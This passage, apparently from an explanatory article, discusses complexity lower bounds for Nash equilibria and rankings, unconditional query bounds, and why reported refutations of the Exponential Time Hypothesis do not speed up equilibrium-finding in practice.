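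Golowich gave one player large blocks and the other small ones, and restricted the values that the first player can assign to a block. This makes log N roughly ε√m, so m is about (log N)²/ε² and the lower bound of about 2^m becomes N^(log N/ε²), with a slightly smaller exponent. If both assumptions hold, halving the error roughly quadruples the exponent for any algorithm. The PCP theorem settles one of the assumptions but provides no running-time bound by itself, so Golowich's result still depends on the hypothesis for PPAD.

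### Results that never used the hypothesis

Most of the hardness results for equilibria and rankings depend on weaker assumptions or on none:

| Result | True unless |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every listed two-player game | PPAD = P |
| None finds the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, α-Rank's top profile in a succinct game, or a Kemeny ranking | P = NP |
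| None decides whether a profile of a graphical game is in a sink equilibrium | P = PSPACE |
| Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with many players can take exponentially many payoff queries | No exceptions |

Rubinstein's 2016 paper shows that the query bound in the last row holds even if a fixed fraction of the players are allowed to gain more than the permitted error by switching strategies. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) argues that the October refutations make unconditional bounds more important, but notes that proving them for general computers is far beyond current techniques. Researchers therefore prove them for restricted kinds of algorithm.

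The sampling method belongs to one such kind. It tests the same list of candidate strategies in every game of a given size and uses the payoffs only to check each candidate. Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that such a list must have quasipolynomial length, and *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* strengthens their bound. The paper constructs a family of games in which an equilibrium of one is far from every approximate equilibrium of the others, so no candidate works for two of them. A faster algorithm would therefore have to use the payoffs to decide which candidates to try.

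### Why the new algorithms do not find equilibria faster

Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes a reason to believe that no faster algorithm exists, but someone still has to find one. The reductions behind these lower bounds turn formulas into games. To use the October algorithms on a game, one has to turn the game into a formula, which may be very large.

For a two-player game with 100 strategies per player, a formula that checks whether a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium must add up entries from a table of 20,000 payoffs. If the formula has only one variable per payoff and the hidden constant is 1, the new bound is about 10^1913 steps. That is far more than the 10^430 pairs of samples the sampling method tries at an error of 0.1, or the 1.6 × 10^60 pairs of supports in an exact search.

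The hidden constant is also much larger than 1. Szeider found that the OpenAI algorithm that attains the main bound is an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in the proof checker Lean, and found that it correctly expresses a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

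Dias and Lima asked when the proved bound falls below 2^n. OpenAI's general bound would fall below 2^n at about 10^32 variables if its hidden constant were 2, and at about 10^126 if it were 3. They also extracted the constants from the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. With these constants, the bound stays above 2^n until the total number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion digits to write in binary.

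Better constants would not help with every problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that some problems on graphs with n points have natural encodings with about n log n variables, and dividing that exponent by roughly √(log n) does not bring it below n. The same difficulty arises with rankings. A formula that gives each of 39 language models a six-bit position has 234 variables, before adding any to count disagreements, so the new bound is at least 2^100 if the hidden constant is 1. The method that builds the best order for every subset of the models considers only 2^39 subsets.
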